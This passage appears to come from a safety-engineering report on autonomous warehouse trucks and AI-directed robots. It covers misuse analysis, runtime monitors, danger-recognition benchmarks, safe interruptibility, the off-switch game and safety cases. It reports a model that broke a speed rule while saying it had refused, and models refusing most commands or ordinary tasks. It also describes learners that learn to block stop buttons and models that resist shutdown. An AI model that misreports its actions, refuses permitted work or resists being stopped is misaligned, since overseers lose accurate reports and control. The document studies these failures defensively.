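The last step needs careful wording. CEN-CENELEC reports that European trade unions object to the term "tolerable risk" in the draft of ISO 12100, because the Machinery Regulation uses only the term "residual risk". A European authority may therefore not accept a record that simply declares the remaining risk tolerable. The record should state what risk remains and why the maker could not reduce it further.

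### Comparing intended with observed behaviour

Estimates of how often people break a rule are usually guesses, but a company can measure the rate. In a manufacturing project described by the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, engineers sorted human actions near a robot arm into intended use, accidental access and foreseeable misuse. For each task, they wrote down which areas the worker and the robot should occupy. Cameras tracked the worker's position, and software compared it with the plan. The software also checked whether the worker and robot came within 0.5 metres of each other, which the project allowed only during shared tasks.

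Over many cycles with different workers, unintended use should stand out from the normal pattern. According to the guidance, a mismatch is only a first hint, because the worker may have departed from the procedure or whoever wrote it may have misunderstood the job.

The warehouse company can do something similar without tracking anyone, because each truck logs where and when its scanner stops it. A stop in a closed aisle when the supervisor has authorised no entry suggests that someone went in without asking. Suppose the trucks log 70 such stops in four weeks, and camera footage shows that loose wrapping caused 40 and people caused 30. If a truck is close enough to detect only one entry in five, people entered about 150 times.

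### Entering a robot aisle to save time

The footage shows that most of these people were picking up fallen cartons. The job takes 20 seconds, but asking the supervisor, waiting for the trucks to halt and reporting back takes four minutes. At 30 encounters in four weeks, the company should expect about 390 a year. If the scanner system fails once in 1,000 encounters, as in the earlier illustration, and every failure leads to a collision, there would be 0.39 collisions a year, or about one every two and a half years. Some people would get out of the way, but they have little room in a narrow aisle.

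The company fits raised edges to the shelves so that fewer cartons fall, which follows Annex III's principle of limiting the need for people to intervene. It also installs interlocked gates that halt the trucks in the aisle. Entering properly now takes 15 seconds instead of four minutes, so entering without permission saves almost no time. A bigger sign would not have shortened the procedure. If unprotected entries fall by 90 per cent, the same calculation gives one collision in about 26 years.

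The gates also give people a reason to defeat them, because each opening delays deliveries. In DGUV's survey, 45 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked gates, compared with 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers. The company therefore keeps the scanners and compares their records with those from the gates. If a truck stops for a person in an aisle whose gate is apparently closed, someone has to investigate.

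### Silencing alerts

Suppose the trucks send the supervisor 120 alerts an hour, only two of which require her to act. At five seconds each, acknowledging them takes ten minutes of every hour. She turns off the sound, and then does not notice that a truck has stopped across a fire exit until she next looks at its picture.

When an operator mutes a machine and silences its warnings of danger, her employer might send her on a course, but the fault lies mainly in the design. The maker should not have offered a mute control that also silences those warnings. Annex III requires that information for controlling a machine not overload the operator, and that warnings be unambiguous and easy to perceive. It also forbids changes to settings, including those made by operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation.

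The maker moves routine events to a log, which leaves six alerts an hour. The supervisor can turn down danger alerts but cannot mute them. Acknowledging the six alerts takes 30 seconds an hour, so she has little reason to silence them.

However, the new filter might remove an important alert. To check, the maker runs four weeks of old alerts through it. At two important alerts an hour for 16 hours a day, the test covers 896 important alerts. If the filter keeps all of them, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that it removes fewer than about one in 300 important alerts of the kinds that occurred in those weeks. Rare dangers that did not arise in that period still need a separate test.

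### Using the emergency stop as a pause

The autonomous trucks leave a packing bench three minutes after arriving, even if the packer hasn't finished. When she needs more time, she presses the emergency stop. The incentive assessment would miss this misuse because it looks for reasons to defeat a protective device, and she is using one. Asking what she gains by pressing the stop would reveal it.

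Pressing the stop button on a stationary truck does no immediate harm, but doing it repeatedly creates a danger. If packers do this 60 times a day and each restart takes 30 seconds, the supervisor spends half an hour a day on restarts. With one real emergency a year, only about one press in 22,000 is a response to danger. Packers get used to releasing buttons that colleagues have left pressed, and the supervisor gets used to giving the start order. They may then restart a truck while the fitter who pressed its button is still underneath.

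The better solution is to make the truck wait until the packer presses a "finished" button, with a lamp that reminds her after five minutes, so that she no longer needs the emergency stop to make it wait. Penalties might make people hesitate in a real emergency, and a cover over the emergency stop would slow down everyone who needs it. The company can check the result by counting emergency stop presses, and if there are still ten a day, it should ask the packers what else they are using the button for.

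Schaub and Badke-Schaub argue in *Design to fail?* (2024) that planning for failure and misuse can stimulate innovation as well as improve safety. The "finished" button is a modest example, since it also saves the supervisor half an hour.

### What warnings and disclaimers are worth

Warnings rank last among protective measures because they reduce risk only when users act on them. A warning sign can help a visitor who does not know that the trucks have no drivers, but it is much less likely to stop a packer who passes it every day and has decided that the short cut is worth the risk.

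A disclaimer is a still weaker measure. Wandelbots' *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a page of the manual for the robot software NOVA, classes any use beyond the intended one as reasonably foreseeable misuse and disclaims all liability for resulting damage. The examples include running robots while people are in the danger area and operating with bypassed parts. Because others combine Wandelbots' software with robots, much of the duty to protect people falls on whoever builds the complete system. That builder could use the list as a starting point.

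A truck maker that listed foreseeable misuses and disclaimed liability for them would weaken its own case. Under Annex III, a maker that calls a misuse foreseeable must design for it, so the authorities could ask about every misuse on the list. A disclaimer also does nothing to prevent injuries. It may settle who pays in a dispute between two businesses, but under European product liability law a producer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

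An assessor can test a proposed measure by supposing that people ignore it. Ignoring a sign leaves the risk unchanged, but the scanner still stops the truck if someone ignores the rule about aisles. Removing the motive often works better than either, because people then have no reason to look for a way round. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. When DGUV asked what prevents tampering, 72 per cent of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, 67 per cent chose a clear commitment by management and 44 per cent chose more regular safety instruction. These are the opinions of experienced people, and the survey did not test whether the measures work.

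Motives can also return. A bonus for deliveries per hour would give the shift leader a new reason to resent the gates, even if their design had not changed. The company should therefore use one measure to remove the motive and another to protect people who misbehave anyway.

### When nobody foresaw the misuse

Makers can fairly object that no list of misuses will ever be complete, because people are inventive. Guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme on robots that share a workspace with people supports this objection. The guidance applies a systematic method of hazard analysis but finds no criterion for deciding when the list of unsafe actions or their causes is complete. If every combination is reviewed, the number of cases to consider grows very quickly.

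The law requires makers to account only for misuse that is reasonably foreseeable. A maker doesn't have to predict why someone is in an aisle to protect them, because the scanner stops the truck for anyone it detects, whether or not they are allowed to be there. General limits on speed and force also protect against misuse that nobody has thought of.

Makers have to learn about other misuse from how their machines are used. Once a customer reports that packers treat the emergency stop as a pause, the maker can hardly call this unforeseeable in the next model. ISO's draft standard tells designers to use the accident, incident and malfunction history of similar machines and the experience of their users. Official statistics will come too slowly to help much, because the regulation requires member states to send the Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls" only every five years.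 The regulation also requires machines to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload, but solely to prove compliance when an authority asks. A maker who wants to study misuse should therefore arrange separate reports with customers.

Those reports will be incomplete if workers expect punishment for admitting to a shortcut. The company can promise not to penalise anyone who reports one, and it can check the reports against the trucks' own records of stops.

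Software updates then let the maker correct some problems on trucks already in service. A single update can install the "finished" button's logic on 200 trucks overnight. It also changes what people gain from breaking the rules, so the maker should repeat the second step of the analysis before releasing it. For example, if a truck now waits indefinitely, packers may start using it as a shelf.

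## Robot misbehaviour and the limits placed around the controller

A robot can do something dangerous even when everyone around it follows the rules. Its brakes may wear out, its scanner may miss a ladder, or its software may have learned behaviour that nobody intended. Makers can't rule out all such misbehaviour in a complex controller, so they usually place limits around the controller that apply regardless of what it does.

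### Four causes of misbehaviour

The right measure depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example on the trucks | Measure that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A brake spring breaks | Duplicate parts, automatic self-tests, and wiring that stops the truck when a signal is lost |
| Sensing limit | The scanner's beam passes under a ladder that sticks out of a rack | A second kind of sensor, a lower speed, or a ban on use where the sensor works badly |
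| Design error | The route planner's map shows a new packing bench as open floor | Review and testing, plus a protective stop that does not use the map |
| Learned behaviour nobody intended | A planner rewarded for fast deliveries learns to cut corners close to people | Limits enforced by something outside the learned program |

Performance levels, which grade how rarely a safety function fails, deal mainly with component faults. A truck that has learned to take shortcuts has no broken part, so it passes every self-test.

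One event can have several possible causes. *Physical AI* gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Investigators can tell these causes apart only with records from each part of the system. In the Tempe crash, investigators used such records to trace the failure to the design of the software rather than the sensors.

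Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, add a cause of misbehaviour that affects only robots that keep learning while they work. Such a robot sometimes tries an unfamiliar action to find out whether it gives good results, and the action may be dangerous.

### What the law requires of a controller that changes

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Nobody has settled whether these rules, or those on outside assessment, cover a network that the maker froze before sale.

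The controller must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For the trucks, the maker could define the permitted aisles, a top speed for each aisle, and a list of jobs. The movement limits are fairly easy to enforce, because a simple program can compare the truck's position and speed with a map. The task limits are harder to enforce, because a truck that has learned to shove a stuck pallet out of its way may stay within its aisle and speed limit while doing something nobody approved. Limiting the motors' pushing force would prevent some of this behaviour.

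The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot's route planner may learn a quicker route, but it may not shorten the scanner's protective field.

A learned change can raise the risk without changing any safety setting. Suppose the trucks' planner learns that the route past the packing benches is faster, and encounters with pedestrians rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. If the scanner system fails once in 1,000 encounters, the expected number of collisions rises from one to two a year. The maker should therefore include a limit on traffic past the benches in the trucks' movement space.

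Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This is separate from the five-year log of interventions and software versions. The regulation doesn't specify which data to record. A 50-byte entry ten times a second would produce about 11 gigabytes per truck in a year of 6,000 hours, which costs little to store. But if a learned camera system misses a person, those entries may not show why, so the maker would also want the images from around each stop and near miss.

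Finally, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe. Stopping a truck doesn't correct it, because the same behaviour returns when it restarts. Engineers usually can't fix a neural network by editing one faulty rule, and retraining and retesting it may take weeks. A practical solution is to keep the last approved software version on every truck, ready to restore, and to place limits around the controller that the maker can tighten the same day.

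### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Engineers can enforce such limits with a separate safety layer, an approach often called runtime assurance. The main controller may be a neural network that nobody fully understands, so the design treats it as untrusted. A monitor, a program short enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, checks the main controller's planned actions. A backup controller does one simple thing reliably, which on the trucks is to brake in a straight line to a standstill.

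The three work together in a loop:

1. The main controller proposes a motion for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor calculates where the truck would come to rest if it carried out that motion and then braked.
3. If the truck would stop within the space that the scanner reports as clear, the motion goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the motion and the backup controller brakes.
5. The main controller regains control only when there is some room to spare, so that control does not flicker between the two.

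The monitor must act before even full braking would be too late, so it approves a motion only if the truck could still stop safely afterwards. If the next proposal fails the check, the truck can still use the braking manoeuvre from the previous check. So if the truck starts in a safe position, it remains in one after every step, even if the main controller proposes the worst possible motion every time.

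The same check gives a speed limit. The stopping distance, calculated as before from the speed *v*, the delay *t* and the deceleration *a*, must not exceed the clear space *D*:

*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*) ≤ *D*

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*² × *t*² + 2 × *a* × *D*) − *a* × *t*.

With 1.5 m of clear space, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², the speed limit is √(0.2025 + 4.5) − 0.45, or about 1.7 m/s. The truck's top speed of 2 m/s would be too fast, because the truck needs 1.9 m to stop from that speed. With only 0.5 m of clear space, the limit falls to about 0.85 m/s.

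### What the guarantee assumes

The formula assumes that the robot's speed is steady during the delay, the floor is dry and the person stands still. But an untrusted controller might be accelerating the robot when the monitor intervenes. The table shows how the limit changes when one assumption fails, with the clear space kept at 1.5 m.

| What happens | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.7 m/s |
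| The truck gains speed at 1 m/s² during the delay | 1.4 m/s |
| Water halves the braking | 1.3 m/s |
| The person walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| The last three happen together | 0.1 m/s |

A monitor that allowed for every condition at once would bring the trucks almost to a halt near people. The maker has to choose which conditions the monitor covers and handle the others another way, such as by keeping the floor dry. Leaving an assumption unstated is dangerous because if the monitor assumes a dry floor and allows 1.7 m/s, a truck on a wet floor would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it reached the person.

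The guarantee also depends on what the sensors can measure. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that rewrote parts of their own control software for a simulated robot arm. A gate admitted a new fact into the software only if a measurement from the robot's tools supported it. Seven test runs were unsafe, all with rewritten software, and in each one the first contact was at the back of the gripper's right finger. With the gripper pointing straight down, this part sits 12 mm below the tip, but the tools reported only the tip's position. In six of the runs, the agent lowered the tip to 12 mm above the table, which left the finger almost touching it. Because no tool could measure this hazard, the gate kept facts about it out of the software.

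A scanner near floor level has a similar blind spot if a truck's load sticks out above it. The monitor would correctly calculate the stopping distance from the scanner to a person, but the load would hit that person half a metre sooner.

The backup controller must also bring the robot to a safe state. For a walking robot, that means a controlled descent, which takes longer than braking a truck, so the monitor has to intervene earlier.

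### How well AI models recognise danger

The monitor works with distances, but many hazards depend on what an object is. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. Large AI models trained on text and images may recognise a phone and predict that water would damage it, which is one attraction of using them to direct robots.

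ASIMOV, a series of tests from Google DeepMind's robotics team, measures how well such models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second, which includes 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos generated from American hospital reports of injuries. It also includes 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as the heaviest load it may lift. The model must point only to objects that the rule allows.

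GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likeliest injury in the written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average, but did worse on video. In the image test, the models broke the rule 38.6 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, in which time a truck at full speed travels 1.5 m. All three models did better with more time to reason, but a moving robot may not have that time. Newer models have since replaced all three.

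The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared on 30 July 2026. It tests models that direct a robot by calling other software, including a second model that produces the movements. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the test measures whether the directing model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. These abilities matter for the example fleet because a supervisor with twenty trucks depends on the trucks to ask for help at the right time.

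Google DeepMind released a directing model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on the same day. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. It also beat its predecessor and other leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting people. When tested on finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A truck at full speed travels 1.9 m in that time, equal to its entire stopping distance.

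Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach for an earlier model, in which separate low-level systems handle physical protection such as collision avoidance. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour and does not certify a complete robot for a particular site.

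### What AI models do with a robot arm

Recognising danger in a video is easier than avoiding it while moving. Zhu and colleagues gave six recent models direct control of robot arms in RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some tasks had dangerous instructions, such as putting a phone in water. Others had harmless instructions but a hazard along the way, such as a laptop under the path of a full cup. The remaining tasks involved a sudden event, a misleading instruction planted in the scene, or a danger the model had to remember, such as a hot pan. Runs counted as harmful if they caused harm or could have, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

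The team then added LEASH, a set of safety gates. A second, faster AI model scores the task, each proposed action and each hard-to-reverse step, such as opening the gripper. A proposal goes ahead only if its score is above a threshold. The main model also receives the written safety policy that the gates apply.

| Model | Harmful simulated runs | With LEASH | Harmful real runs | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
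| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The gates reduced harm for every model and added less than 2 per cent to the average running time of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in simulation. But 13 runs without harm are weak evidence. Even if they were a fair sample of such tasks, they would show only that the harm rate was below about 21 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The tasks were also chosen to be hazardous, so the harm rates don't predict accidents in ordinary work. The rates also don't measure severity, because a ruined phone and a knife above a hand each count as one harmful run.

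LEASH resembles the monitor on the trucks, but its judge is itself a learned model, and engineers can't verify its scores as they can verify a braking formula. During a long movement, LEASH checks only gripper opening and pouring. Some of the remaining harm came from clumsy motion, as when Grok 4.7 struck the table and hit a camera. A limit on speed and force would protect against that more directly.

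Some models were also too cautious around people. On the real arm, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never managed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or to hand someone a small knife. They often did not begin the task, although the two GPT models rarely declined similar tasks in simulation. Tests in simulation may therefore poorly predict how a robot will behave beside a real person.

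### Following simple rules for a hundred turns

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested whether language models keep to exact rules over a long session. The models directed a humanoid robot in sessions of scripted commands and artificial sensor readings. One of five rules limited the robot to 30 per cent of its top speed when a person was within a metre, and another required it to stop when a person was within half a metre. Each model completed ten sessions of 100 commands, five with the full conversation in memory and five with a shortened version.

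| Model | Violations in 500 commands, full memory | Violations in 500 commands, shortened memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

Newer models have overtaken these small ones, so the violation rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The kinds of failure are more informative. GPT-4o-mini moved the robot at 50 per cent speed with a person 0.6 m away, but wrote in its reply that it had rejected the command. A supervisor who read only the replies would have thought the robot had obeyed the rule. In an early trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its turn, which left the robot unresponsive. A larger Qwen model had no violations in simulation, but it achieved this by refusing 62 per cent of all commands.

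Response time is a more basic problem. The three cloud models typically took about four to six seconds per command. Qwen3 8B, running locally with its full memory, had a median time of 1.26 seconds, in which a truck at full speed travels 2.5 m. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed-rule monitors on the robot should enforce hard limits, while language models handle judgements that are difficult to write as rules, such as not handing someone a tool blade first. For the trucks, a model could suggest slowing down near a group of visitors, but the scanner must still be able to stop the truck without the model.

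### How stops can distort what a robot learns

Experiments have found that some language models resist shutdown and that people can talk some robots controlled by language models into harmful actions. Long before these experiments, researchers studied how a robot that learns from rewards might respond to a stop button.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour actions that increase it. A stop usually reduces the reward. For example, a truck rewarded for deliveries receives nothing while it is halted. The program may therefore learn to avoid whatever tends to come before a stop, even though its designers did not intend the stop as a punishment.

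Riedl and Harrison describe a robot that happens to block the way to its stop button while trying random actions. Nobody can interrupt that trial, so it lasts longer and the robot collects more reward, which leads it to favour blocking the button. It doesn't need to detect the button, because locking a door or disabling the operator would have the same effect on its reward. A truck is more likely to develop a milder version of this behaviour. If the supervisor often halts trucks in aisle 4, the planner may learn to send them past the packing benches instead, where more people walk.

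In their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that the effect depends on the learning algorithm. They examined two common ones, which estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus a discounted value for what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* next action.
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot *actually takes*.

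Suppose entering aisle 4 brings no immediate reward. The best next action there, delivering the load, is worth 10 points, while a forced halt is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning values entering the aisle at 0.9 × 10 = 9, however often the supervisor halts the truck. If she halts it half the time, Sarsa's estimate averages 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the route past the benches is worth 7, the Q-learning truck still takes aisle 4, but the Sarsa truck switches to the bench route.

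Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change. The modified Sarsa updates its estimate using the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

The proof has conditions that a warehouse may not meet. The robot must keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can become certain only gradually, whereas an emergency stop has to work every time from the first day. The proof also treats an interruption as a forced change of action. If an operator drives the robot away from its work, the robot loses reward on the journey back, and Riedl and Harrison warn that even a Q-learning robot may learn from that loss. They propose switching the robot's sensors to a simulation during an interruption, so that it appears to keep earning reward. Building a simulation that the program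 can't distinguish from the real warehouse would be a lot of work for a stop function.

It is simpler to end the robot's learning before it starts work. In Riedl and Harrison's simulation, a robot that was first interrupted after training earned 5,655 points instead of 9,967 and did not try to disable the button. A bias against routes where robots were stopped can still return if the maker trains the next version on records from the fleet. Those records should mark every stop so that engineers can avoid penalising a route for deliveries lost to stops.

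### The off-switch game

A different approach is to design a robot that has a reason to accept being switched off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this idea in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The action is worth *U* to the person, but the robot doesn't know *U* exactly. Switching off is worth zero.

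If the person always makes the right choice, she allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or zero. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is greater than both if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

Suppose a truck's planned move is worth 10 if the aisle is free and −20 if someone is working there out of sight. If the truck's program estimates a 70 per cent chance that the aisle is free, acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she allows the move when the aisle is free and stops it when someone is there.

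The advantage of waiting shrinks when the robot is more confident and the person makes mistakes. At 95 per cent confidence, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 9.5. If the supervisor chooses wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth only 8.45, so the truck calculates that ignoring her is slightly better. The truck's confidence may also be misplaced. If its camera has missed the worker, it will calculate little benefit from waiting, even though this is when it most needs the supervisor's decision.

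The model also assumes that the robot's only goal is to do what the person wants and that it loses nothing by waiting. A planner rewarded for deliveries meets neither condition. The game gives designers a good reason to build uncertainty into a robot's goals, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular truck will stop.

### Why a hardware stop does not need the controller's cooperation

An independent emergency stop works regardless of the planner's objectives. When a packer presses it, the safety logic cuts power to the motors and springs close the brakes. The planner is not part of this circuit, so it cannot make the motors turn, even if it has learned to avoid stops or calculated that ignoring the supervisor would score more points.

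This holds only if the stop really is independent, and makers can lose that independence in several ways.

Many scanners have a short protective field for low speeds and a long one for high speeds. If the scanner gets the truck's speed from the main controller, a false reading of 0.5 m/s could select a field only about a quarter of a metre long. A truck moving at 2 m/s would then hit a person before its brakes began to act. The safety logic should therefore measure wheel speed with its own sensors.

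**Access to the safety software.** If the planner's computer can write to the safety logic, a fault or an attacker could change the protective field. Annex III requires makers to protect safety-critical software from accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any change to its software. This evidence helps investigators after a collision but does not prevent one. The best solution is to give the planner read-only access to the safety logic's state.

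**Shared parts.** Emergency and protective stops depend on the same brakes and floor, and a category 1 stop also depends on the motor drive.

An autonomous truck can park so close to a rack that nobody can reach its stop button, either by accident or because its controller has learned to park that way. Buttons on both sides of the truck and another on the wall make it more likely that someone can reach one.

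If a walking robot's main controller also keeps it upright during a stop, the stop still depends on that controller working correctly. The maker would need a separate balance controller to lower the robot to the ground, or a barrier around the robot.

Even a small overlap in what causes two protective devices to fail can make a joint failure much more likely. Suppose the scanner system fails once in 1,000 encounters and a second protective device fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 100,000 encounters. But if 5 per cent of the scanner system's failures come from a cause that also disables the second device, such as a shared power supply, both fail about once in 17,000. Making the second device ten times more reliable would improve this only to about one in 20,000, so the maker should first give each device its own power supply.

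The maker can test for such overlaps by deliberately making the main controller misbehave. In an empty aisle, an engineer freezes the planner's computer while it is commanding full speed, then presses the stop button and measures the stopping distance. The engineer repeats the test with the network unplugged and with false speed reports. If any of these faults changes the stopping distance, the stop function still depends on something it should be independent of.

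## The safety case: arguing that intervention will work

A truck maker could supply stopping distances, radio surveys and drill records without showing that anyone can stop a truck in time. A safety case explains how such results together support the claim that someone can. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

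### Claims, context, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the truck stops within 1.9 m". The context gives the conditions under which the claim is meant to hold, here a dry floor and a speed of 2 m/s. Without this context, the claim is false, because the truck needs 3.3 m on a wet floor. Evidence is what someone measured, analysed or reviewed. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and why several small claims add up to a larger one.

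SACE comes from the University of York and draws these arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, in which lines connect each claim to the claims and evidence below it. Marks on the diagram show where the writer must also justify confidence in something, such as the completeness of the hazard list. The method has eight stages:

1. Operating context: define what the truck does by itself, where and in what conditions, and the situations it will meet there.
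2. Hazardous scenarios: examine each decision the truck makes and find those that could end badly.
3. Safe operating concept: set rules for the whole truck that prevent those scenarios.
4. Safety requirements: divide the rules into requirements for the scanner, brakes and other parts.
5. Design: justify the design choices against the requirements.
6. Hazardous failures: look for ways the design could deviate. Prompt words help here. "Less", for example, suggests a scanner that detects fewer people than are present.
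7. Operation outside the intended conditions: show that the truck stays safe there too.
8. Verification: test or analyse the truck against its requirements.

A discovery at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revised the last stage.

SACE leaves out safety management after the robot enters service and the extra risks of several robots working together. Both omissions matter for the warehouse. A company could follow SACE for each truck without ever examining the ratio of twenty trucks to one supervisor. SACE also relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", which in Britain would involve the "reasonably practicable" test.

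### When the robot leaves its intended conditions

Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim into two parts, that the robot is safe within its intended conditions and that it remains safe if it leaves them. For the second part, the maker has to show that the robot detects the boundary of those conditions, crosses it safely and then follows a strategy that minimises risk.

Often a robot cannot sense the boundary directly. SACE gives the example of a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car uses the fastest setting of its automatic windscreen wipers as a substitute measurement, which is acceptable because that setting comes on before the rain reaches the limit. The warehouse trucks cannot measure how wet a floor is, but they can detect a slipping wheel. This is a weaker substitute, because a wheel may not slip until the truck brakes hard, and by then it is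 too late. The maker could have the trucks brake gently as a test at the entrance to each aisle.

A truck that detects a wet floor could slow to just under 1.5 m/s. With its braking halved, it would then stop in about 1.9 m, the same distance as at full speed on a dry floor, so the scanner's protective field would still be long enough. If the floor is wet only in patches, the truck should stay slow for a minimum time to avoid repeatedly speeding up and slowing down.

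Another possible strategy is to hand control to a person, but SACE gives several reasons for caution. Operators' skills may fade, as Bainbridge described, they may override a safe action because they misunderstand it, and it may be unclear who is in control. Experiments have also found that a driver can take around 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over from an automated car. A truck at full speed would travel 70 m in that time, so nobody should rely on a person to take over a moving truck. Pressing a stop button is much quicker.

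### A safety case for the warehouse fleet

Suppose the company's top claim is that either a person can bring any truck to a safe state before harm occurs or the truck does so itself. The context is a dry warehouse with 1,000 kg trucks and one trained supervisor for every twenty trucks. The trucks have a top speed of 2 m/s and are limited to 1 m/s where people walk.

Because the claim contains the word "or", the case must specify which half applies to each hazard. The truck itself has to stop for a pedestrian who steps out, while the supervisor has to deal with a spill far ahead or a truck standing across a fire exit. If the case leaves this open, readers may assume that both protections work against every hazard.

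The first five rows of the table follow the chain from hazard to restart, and the last two cover misuse and misbehaviour.

| Subclaim | Evidence it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the supervisor gets an alert for every hazard assigned to her | A staged trial of each hazard; a replay of old alerts through the filter | A spill that no sensor detects |
| Decide: she orders the right action within four seconds | 59 unannounced tests in a row within the limit, some at the end of a shift | Late responses when two trucks call at once |
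| Arrive: the order reaches the truck in 0.3 seconds, or the truck stops after 1 second without a signal | A radio survey with full racks; tests with the network unplugged | A repeated old message that keeps the truck moving |
| Reach a safe state: the truck stops within the distance its scanner allows, or moves clear if standing still is dangerous | Measured stops with the heaviest load and worn brakes; failure rates for the whole stop function | A stopped truck that nobody can move off a fire exit |
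| Stay safe: the truck does not restart until the right person allows it | Tests of every way to release a stop; restart records | A truck that moves when someone releases the button |
| Misuse: predictable shortcuts do not defeat the protections | The five-step misuse analysis; gate and scanner records | A scanner stop for a person in an aisle whose gate reads "closed" |
| Misbehaviour: no command from the planner can prevent a stop | Stops with the planner frozen at full speed and with false speed reports | Any planner fault that lengthens the stopping distance |

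All seven subclaims can be true while the top claim is false. In the earlier examples, the company relied on the supervisor's stop only for hazards at least 12 m ahead. It chose the 1-second timeout assuming that she responds in 2.5 seconds, and gave her a four-second limit assuming that the radio link holds. If she takes four seconds and the link fails just as she presses the button, the alert, her response, the radio delay and the timeout add up to 6.3 seconds, and the truck travels about 13.9 m before it stops. The company would find this problem only by adding up the whole sequence from alert to standstill. It must then either cut her limit to three seconds or rely on her only for hazards at least 14 m ahead.

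The top claim is also too strong, because words such as "any" and "before harm" allow a single counterexample to defeat it. Suppose a packer steps out half a metre in front of a truck that is moving at 1 m/s and needs 0.63 m to stop. The truck hits her at about 0.6 m/s, with 200 joules of kinetic energy, and neither the truck nor any person could have brought it to a safe state before contact. A sound safety case would limit the claim to people who appear beyond the stopping distance, then argue separately that the remaining risk is as low as is reasonably practicable.

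### The nuclear glovebox robot

The best-documented attempt to apply SACE to a working type of robot comes from the British nuclear industry. A glovebox is a sealed container in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. Trained operators are scarce, and the work exposes them to radiation. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic version that would find, cut, clean and package a radioactive sample.

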